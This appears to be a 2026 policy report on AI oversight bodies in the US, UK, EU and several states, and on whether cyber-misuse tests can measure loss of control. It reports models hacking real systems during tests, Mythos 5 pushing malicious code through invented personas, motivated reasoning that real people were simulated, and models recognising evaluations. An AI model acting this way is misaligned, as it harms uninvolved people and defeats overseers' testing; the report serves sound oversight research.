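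The centre got its third name from a campaign to rebrand AI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump made "super intelligence" the executive branch's preferred term for AI, because he thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. The centre soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks hardly changed, although the new name suggests a much more ambitious subject. NIST still directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples.

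Whether the centre's remit covers loss of control depends more on the word "demonstrable" than on the three examples. In 2025 an official could have used that word to exclude loss of control, since nobody had seen a serious case outside an experiment, but after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 an official could use it to include the risk. Another of the centre's tasks is to look for "covert, malicious behavior", which is close to testing whether a model hides its aims. But that task covers only systems made by America's adversaries, so it excludes an American model that deceives its own developer.

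The centre's staff may already be interpreting their remit broadly, much as officials at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission once did. NIST lists guidance from CAISI on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, and the centre's research blog has covered models that cheat on tests. Both subjects are closer to loss of control than to chemical weapons. But the centre has no statutory basis, so a future Commerce Secretary who disliked this work could stop it with a memo.

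### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

The government gives the centre $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, although the United States has most of the leading developers. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), an online reference page, gives the same figure for the institute's first budget. If that is right, the centre's funding has not grown, while AI models have become far more capable.

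It has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

By August, members of Congress wanted to know why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It still posts some work. NIST's list of its postings includes a draft guide to measuring "uplift" (the extra help that AI gives someone with a task), which is open for comment until February 2027, and work on Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. Criticising Chinese models carries little political risk in Washington, but criticising American ones might carry more. Outsiders most need reports on American models to judge whether the centre can stand up to the companies it works with.

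In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. The reported move is a firmer arrangement than the informal request to report to a White House office, which the Associated Press attributed to two unnamed former officials.

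Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

Coordination does seem to be a problem. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump has made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar and has set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. A small centre in the Commerce Department could easily be ignored among so many senior officials. Still, an office that can bring the centre money can also influence what it publishes, so the hopeful and the suspicious readings could both be correct.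 The White House told the Associated Press that it wanted to ensure continued American leadership in the technology, and a damaging report on an American model would be awkward given that aim.

A published report criticising an American company's model would be good evidence that the centre had kept its independence. A larger budget would not be, because a loyal centre might get one too. Staff currently have little protection if they write a critical report. The arrangement is informal, so no document sets out what the White House may ask them to change, and Congress has not passed the bill that would give the centre a legal basis.

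Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in September, according to Lawler. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. The centre would be an obvious choice to check whether the companies keep their promises.

### An order about hacking

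The White House had already passed over the centre when it designed its main programme for testing advanced models. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

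The three agencies must consult several offices about the programme, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The order does not name the department among those the NSA's director should consult when deciding whether to cover a model. The department's limited role was a late addition, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A draft that the White House rejected in May did not include the Commerce Secretary in the consultation.

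A developer that joins the programme gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early so that they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

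The order covers models based only on their hacking ability. A very capable model is likely to be good at both hacking and deception, so the programme may cover many of the systems that humans could lose control of. But the NSA's benchmark would measure whether a model can break into a network, and the order does not require testing whether it might do so against its developer's wishes. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from safety, such as making AI systems follow human values, to security against outside threats.

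American policy still addresses control of AI. In a separate memorandum that June, Trump told the national security agencies to make sure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement protects the government as a user of AI and could give the agencies a reason to develop better tests of control, but it makes no one responsible for a dangerous system the government never buys.

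Other criticisms concern the agencies' independence. In its October paper on the order, the Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, imagined an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model and refusing it to the other.

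On 3 August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, a White House official announced that the voluntary AI testing framework was ready (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the start date for companies was also undisclosed.

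The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret, because a published test of hacking skills could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. Those reasons do not justify hiding which models the framework covers or what a company agrees to when it joins. Conner (2026) was still asking about both in October in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

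### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out compulsory licensing, Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

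Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. Under American export law, the Commerce Department can send such a letter to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have often used these letters to restrict chip sales to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, and there was no precedent for a ban on every foreign national, including people living in the United States.

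Anthropic believed the government was worried about reported ways to bypass its models' safeguards. The company considered these bypasses minor and common to other AI models. A senior official, however, blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Relations were already bad because the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February. Some observers suspected a vendetta.

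After two weeks of negotiation, the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The letter lifting this part of the ban, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

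CAISI's role in the decision is still unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the models. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he replied that this was the job of other parts of the department and cited CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision had no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind it. The department has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

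### Power outside the testing body

The episode weakens one objection to extending a body like CAISSI, which is that it lacks its own power to stop a model. A testing centre does not need that power if another agency can act on its findings, and that agency can act very quickly. In 2012 the US government could find no workable legal way to limit who read two papers about bird flu, but in 2026 a single letter ended public access to two of the world's most capable AI models on the day it arrived.

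But the legal basis is shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that export rules cover the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. Someone who uses an AI model sees its answers but never its weights or code. The letter also applied to foreigners from all countries, although it cited a rule about military intelligence in only some of them. The department could reply that competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

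Export law is also poorly suited to dealing with loss of control. It restricts who may receive a technology, which makes sense if the danger is that a foreign government will misuse it. But a system that resists its developer's instructions is dangerous even on the developer's own computers, whatever the staff's nationality. Lutnick's letter would have let Anthropic's American employees go on using both models inside the company. If the government suspected loss of control, it would want to examine the system, limit what it could do and perhaps shut it down, and an export licence is not designed for any of these.

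The threat of a ban also changes a testing centre's relations with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had given the centre early access to their models since 2024, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, noted in May. A bad test result then led mainly to advice, but since June companies have had to consider that it might get a product banned. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the framework. Fear may well persuade more developers to take part, but it may also make their engineers less willing to volunteer problems the testers have missed. Such voluntary reports are especially valuable when nobody has a dependable test.

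OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later suggests that the threat worked. The company had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad release. Conner concluded that a voluntary programme had in effect become a licensing system. He accepted that some action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and he wanted Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

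Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how far the government could take this. An article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The James Madison Institute warned that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool, whoever designed it. By contrast, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that the order's benchmark could be the basis for a workable compulsory system, because a regulator first has to measure when a model has become dangerous. That is a reasonable hope for hacking, but there is no such benchmark yet for loss of control.

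In the United States, responsibility for testing AI models, deciding which ones to watch and withdrawing them is split among agencies that work under different rules. Giving CAISI a larger remit would improve testing, but to make that remit effective, Congress would also have to specify which findings oblige another agency to act.

### Britain drops the word "safety"

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In the institute's founding paper, the government gave it four subjects to test: dual-use abilities, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The government also stated in the paper that the institute was not a regulator.

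In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which it would run with the Home Office.

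The British announcement resembled the American one that came four months later, and critics feared that the institute would abandon longer-term dangers, but its work since then suggests that it has not. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI system could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with £15 million, to study how to make advanced AI systems behave as people intend. Both institutes changed their names, but the British one kept working on loss of control while the American one stopped mentioning it, so a body's research programme is a better guide to its remit than its name.

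The institute is the best existing example of the extension that supporters have in mind, because it has the money and the record, and it works on both misuse and loss of control. But it depends on the consent of developers, most of them American. It is also part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister could change its priorities as easily as Kyle changed its name. In November 2024 Kyle promised to make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding and the institute more independent, but he had not brought in such a law by the time he renamed the institute.

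American policy could also cut off the British institute's access to models. Conner asked whether the secret framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could no longer test the most capable American models before release, and it would have no legal means of restoring that access.

### Rules that name loss of control

The European Union has gone furthest in writing loss of control into its rules. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance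 to having its goals changed.

A company that signs the code agrees to assess these risks, set limits on the risk it will accept, and normally bring in independent evaluators. It must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and has five days to report a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. But the code is one way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on every developer of such models, so Meta must show by other means that it meets them.

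The AI Office also has the powers that the British and American testers lack. The Act lets the European Commission, which includes the office, demand documents, evaluate a model itself or hire experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are new, and their strength depends on whether the Commission is willing to use them against American companies while the US government objects to foreign regulation. CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

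California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts from the size of the possible harm rather than from people's loss of authority over a system, as the European code does. It covers "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model could do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

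Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks posed by models they use only internally. Neither export controls nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's ban on deployment covers such internal use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

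The duty to report incidents is narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls counts without an injury, but only if it greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in a test and injured nobody, could easily fall outside both definitions. This illustrates LawAI's worry that state laws may suit such incidents poorly.

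New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and the trade site The Paypers reported in November that New York had opened registration for these developers. As a financial regulator, the department knows how to inspect powerful companies and enforce deadlines, but it will have to hire or borrow people who understand AI systems.

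Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could address the main weakness of the other two laws, which is that they rely heavily on what companies say about themselves. But audits can only be as good as the auditors' methods, and an auditor may find it much easier to confirm that a company followed its own plan than to judge whether the plan would keep a model under control.

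Unlike voluntary testing, the California and New York laws oblige companies to think about loss of control and disclose part of what they find, though neither state requires a developer to get a permit before releasing a model. But an emergency office or an attorney general cannot test a model without outside help, and the British and American bodies that know how to test one cannot compel a company to do anything. Of the bodies described here, the EU's AI Office comes closest to having both the ability to test models and the power to compel companies.

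AI testing bodies vary as much in their legal permanence as in their legal powers. A government can reverse what it set up by announcement with another announcement, but a legislature has to vote to change a statute. Congress could also pass a federal law that overrides the states' rules.

| Body | Risks in its remit | Legal power | Who can change or close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign AI systems | None; voluntary agreements | Commerce Secretary, the president or Congress |
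| NSA, under EO 14409 (US) | Hacking ability | Decides which models are covered; developers take part voluntarily | The president or Congress |
| Export control bureau (US) | Spread of sensitive technology to foreigners | Can require licences, though its authority over access to AI models is disputed | Congress; courts can limit its powers |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Cyber, chemical, biological and criminal misuse; loss of control | None; voluntary access | Ministers |
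| AI Office (EU) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Information, evaluations, fines, restriction or withdrawal of models | The Commission can reorganise it; the EU's Parliament and Council can amend the AI Act |
| Office of Emergency Services and attorney general (California) | Catastrophic risks, including evading control | Compulsory plans and reports; fines up to $1 million per violation | State legislature; Congress could override the law |
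| Department of Financial Services and attorney general (New York) | Much the same as California | Compulsory plans and reports from 2027; fines up to $3 million | State legislature; Congress could override the law |
| State of Illinois, under SB 315 | Similar to California | Independent audits from 2028 | State legislature; Congress could override the law |

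## Whether tests for misuse can also measure loss of control

An oversight body can make little use of its legal powers if its tests measure the wrong danger. The EU's AI Office, for example, can order a developer to withdraw a model, but first it needs good evidence that people could lose control of that model. Supporters of extending existing bodies expect testers who have worked on hacking and weapons to be able to supply this evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers the best chance to check this, because in 2026 it tested some models for both misuse and loss of control. Both sides of the argument can also draw support from one of its hacking tests, which went wrong that July.

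### How a misuse test works

To test for misuse, testers choose a task that represents something a criminal or hostile state might want to do, such as breaking into a company's network. They switch off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse, because a determined attacker might get around them. Then they measure how often the model succeeds alone, or how much further people get with its help than without it. Finally, they compare the result with a threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or government has decided stronger precautions are necessary.

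The task has to get harder as models improve. AISI started in 2023 by questioning chatbots and moved on to "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model looks for weaknesses in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack combines many, so AISI also builds simulated networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, but the network was small and poorly defended.

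AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, keeps its office, management and research systems separate, and runs software on its computers that looks for attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike in earlier ranges, the builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Each model started on a machine that could reach the network, but with no password for it. To succeed, it had to obtain the scrambled password of the research system's chief administrator.

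Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

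The last step was to compare this with OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability. A model meets it if, among other possibilities, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI gave the models a goal but no instructions for reaching it, and they did original security research and built some of their own tools. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

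The test was easier than AISI had intended. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) quotes AISI's admission that a mistake in setting up the router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Nobody was defending the network, and some of Windows' built-in protections were off for technical reasons. But the models might have been more effective with a bigger budget or a human guide, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

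These faults make the result less exact but still useful. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the easier start cannot by itself explain why the newer models succeeded. AISI can also correct the router, repeat the test and see how much the success rate falls. Misuse testing is now fairly mature, in that its practitioners can usually tell how a mistake affected their result and what to do about it.

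### Asking what a model tends to do

Part of a loss-of-control assessment works the same way. A system needs certain abilities to escape control, and a tester can set it tasks that require them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* already tracks how well models do on simplified versions of two such tasks, copying themselves to other computers and carrying out AI research.

The assessment also has to find out whether a system would use these abilities when nobody wanted it to. In a misuse test, the tester tells the model to attack. To measure this tendency, the tester has to give the model a legitimate task, leave a forbidden shortcut open and see whether the model takes it. The resulting rate of bad behaviour depends heavily on which situations the tester thought of, and it is informative only if the model behaves much the same outside the test.

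Because no single test can settle the matter, assessors also examine the developer's overall argument that its model is safe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as "relatively lightweight", since they had only the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Cyber testers rely less on the developer's evidence because they can try the attack themselves. A government body checking a developer's argument about control would need to see the evidence behind it and be free to publish its opinion.

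### The hacking tests that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI's cyber testers unintentionally measured a tendency. To compare two cyber ranges, they ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, with the developers' filters switched off and open internet access for downloading tools. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. They found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

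AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the test's limits, in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no resulting harm, but it thought that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on somebody being vigilant.

Developers had similar trouble. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) took this as a sign that some of the riskiest behaviour can appear before a model's release. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity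 incidents* (2026) says the same outside partner built all four tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had connected them by mistake. A larger search, of 481 million records, found no other case as serious.

This gives some support for extending existing testing bodies. AISI said its incident was the first time it had seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and a hacking test revealed them. The models had powerful tools, hours to work and a task hard enough to encourage a shortcut. Cyber testers already knew how to create these conditions. A separate body that mainly questioned models about their intentions might have learned much less, since Mythos 5 often gave the right answers when researchers later asked it about the attack.

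Critics of extension can reply that the testers made the discovery by accident, in a test that harmed outsiders. AISI had isolated the models from its own computer systems, and none of them tried to break out, but it had done little to protect the public from them. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before the alarm, which came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its staff also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

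These look like the mistakes of people whose work had prepared them for a different danger. In a misuse test, the tester plays the dangerous person, so it is easy to think of the model as a tool that does only what its user wants. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains what happened, because Mythos 5 also broke the rules in runs where it had the information it needed.

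Setup errors in this kind of work are more dangerous than they used to be. The router mistake in Zero Energy made a number harder to interpret, but the mistake by Anthropic's partner exposed real organisations to attack. Several American agencies have since tried to raise standards. In October the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and CAISSI jointly advised developers to monitor test environments with outside tools, decide in advance when to shut a test down and let independent auditors check their controls. They also warned against relying only on other AI systems to restrain a model. The guidance is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*), but it involves CAISSI in containing AI systems.

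### From an accident to an experiment

After the incident, AISI's researchers investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. During long tasks, software regularly replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator imitating the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would hurt anyone.

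*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between the model's answers and its actions. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the test, but after 16 it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this part of the study showed a similar gap, though its size depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

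Mythos 5's written reasoning often described the maintainer as simulated, for reasons that did not hold up. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue the task.

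They also built a general test from the incident and ran it on eight models. Each of its 100 simulated scenarios gives a model a hacking challenge and measures whether it will attack someone unconnected with the challenge. Less than three months after the accident, a body that had set out to measure whether a model could attack a network could also measure whether a model would attack people it had not been told to attack.

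This is the best available evidence that a testing body can extend its methods to loss of control, but it is weaker evidence that cyber expertise alone would be enough. Two of the investigators, Alexandra Souly and Robert Kirk, also worked on *EvalDetectBench*, a study of how well models recognise tests, so the institute already employed people who understood the problem. A body staffed only by security engineers might have just closed the internet connection.

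### When the model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues left the results for one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the reconstruction of the July incident because the model detected the simulation too often to trust them.

AI models seem to be getting better at telling when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. Among the commercial models, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

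A model that recognizes a loss-of-control test may behave well because it is being checked, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences. Misuse tests can also mislead, since a model might deliberately perform below its ability. But if a model breaks into the network during a cyber test, the tester at least learns that it has that ability.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which does not show how often a model suspects a test unprompted during a task. The frequency matters because testers who discard the runs in which a model suspected a test have less evidence left. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 100 scenarios. Testers can estimate the highest rate of bad behaviour still reasonably consistent with this result by finding the rate, p, at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time. For n runs, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 3% for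 100 runs. If the testers discard 90 runs because the model suspected a test, the limit for the remaining ten is about 26%. Even this assumes that the ten are typical of real use, and that the model did not recognise the test without mentioning it.

However, discarding every run in which the model suspected a test is probably too strict. A person who wonders whether a caller is a mystery shopper may still serve the caller as usual. Testers need to know how much the suspicion changes a model's behaviour, and there is little evidence on this. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of the records it audited, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post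 on the forum LessWrong, the company says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether models are improving. In the reconstruction of the July incident, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as people intend. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they know they are being evaluated. Both organisations are competent and studied the same incident, so their disagreement shows that good behaviour in a test currently settles little about whether models are improving.

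Some evaluators have decided that they cannot draw a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. That was honest, but a government body with a legal deadline might find it hard to decline.

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that nobody could get hurt when it was dealing with real people. Before then, a developer might have used the same reasoning to dismiss bad behaviour in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues add that some models describe themselves as being in a simulation even in ordinary use. They advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model believed about its situation.

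### What carries over and what does not

Secure facilities built for misuse tests can also be used to test for loss of control, after some rebuilding. A network designed to keep thieves away from a model may do little to stop the model from reaching other people's computers. AISI no longer grants open internet access by default in its cyber tests, and in August it promised monitoring that could flag or block an action in real time. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That principle would apply equally well to tests of hacking, biology or deception.

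Access to models carries over too, and it may be an existing body's most valuable asset. AISI's researchers could run several companies' models without their filters and read all of the models' written reasoning, including parts the public never sees. AISI and Anthropic also agreed on terms that let a few people at each organisation study the unedited records of the incident. But when the researchers wondered whether Mythos 5's safety training worked less well during long tasks than in conversation, they could not investigate without detailed information about how Anthropic had trained it. Cyber testers seldom need this information, so an access agreement written for misuse tests may well leave it out.

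Experience of testing agents helps with tests for both misuse and loss of control. Someone who has built a convincing company network for a hacking test can build one for a test of obedience, and knows how to search thousands of pages of records of an agent's activity. But the same people have to do both. Zero Energy took five months to build and the Astra models beat it at the first attempt, so AISI's cyber staff already need a harder range. Axios reported in July that testers were short of computing power and that some were getting far less time with each model before its release. If a government adds loss of control to a body's work without adding staff, the existing staff will probably put the urgent and familiar tests first.

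Thresholds for misuse tests do not carry over to tests for loss of control. One clear success can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but there is no agreed rate at which a dangerous tendency becomes unacceptable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Both rates come from an unusually difficult task with the safeguards off, and nobody knows how to convert them into rates for ordinary office work. Very low rates also matter. If a model did something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000, 122 test runs would have about a 1% chance of catching it, but a company that used the model for a million such tasks could expect about 100 cases.

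Testers also can't trust what they observe in tests for loss of control as much as they can in tests for misuse. A cyber tester who suspects that a model could do better can give it more time, better tools or a larger budget. A tester who suspects that a model is behaving well because it recognises the test can't resolve that doubt by running more scenarios of the same kind, since those results would be equally doubtful. More realistic simulations may help, and AISI is working on them. Outside observers might also watch systems in real use, but in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

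This affects what a law can sensibly ask of a testing body. OpenAI's plan would send the most capable models through CAISSI's evaluation before release. The centre could report with some confidence how capable a model is at hacking. If a model misbehaved in tests for loss of control, the centre could report that and describe the circumstances, which might be reason enough to delay a release. But a pass would show only that the model behaved well in situations it may have recognised as tests.

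## How fast a remit can change

A good test for loss of control is of little use if the people who can run it aren't authorised to. The table shows how long several changes of remit took after someone in authority had recognised the need, alongside one measure of AI progress.

| Change | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on gene therapy | *Splicing Life*, 1982 | *Points to Consider*, 1985 | 1985 − 1982 = 3 years |
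| Review of research on pandemic pathogens | NSABB's advice on the bird flu papers, December 2011 | US health department's framework, December 2017 | December 2017 − December 2011 = 6 years |
| End of special reviews of gene therapy | Institute of Medicine's report, 2014 | NIH's reform, 2019 | 2019 − 2014 = 5 years |
| Ban on federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research | Executive Order 14292, 5 May 2025 | New federal policy, 20 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 − 5 May 2025 = 14½ months |
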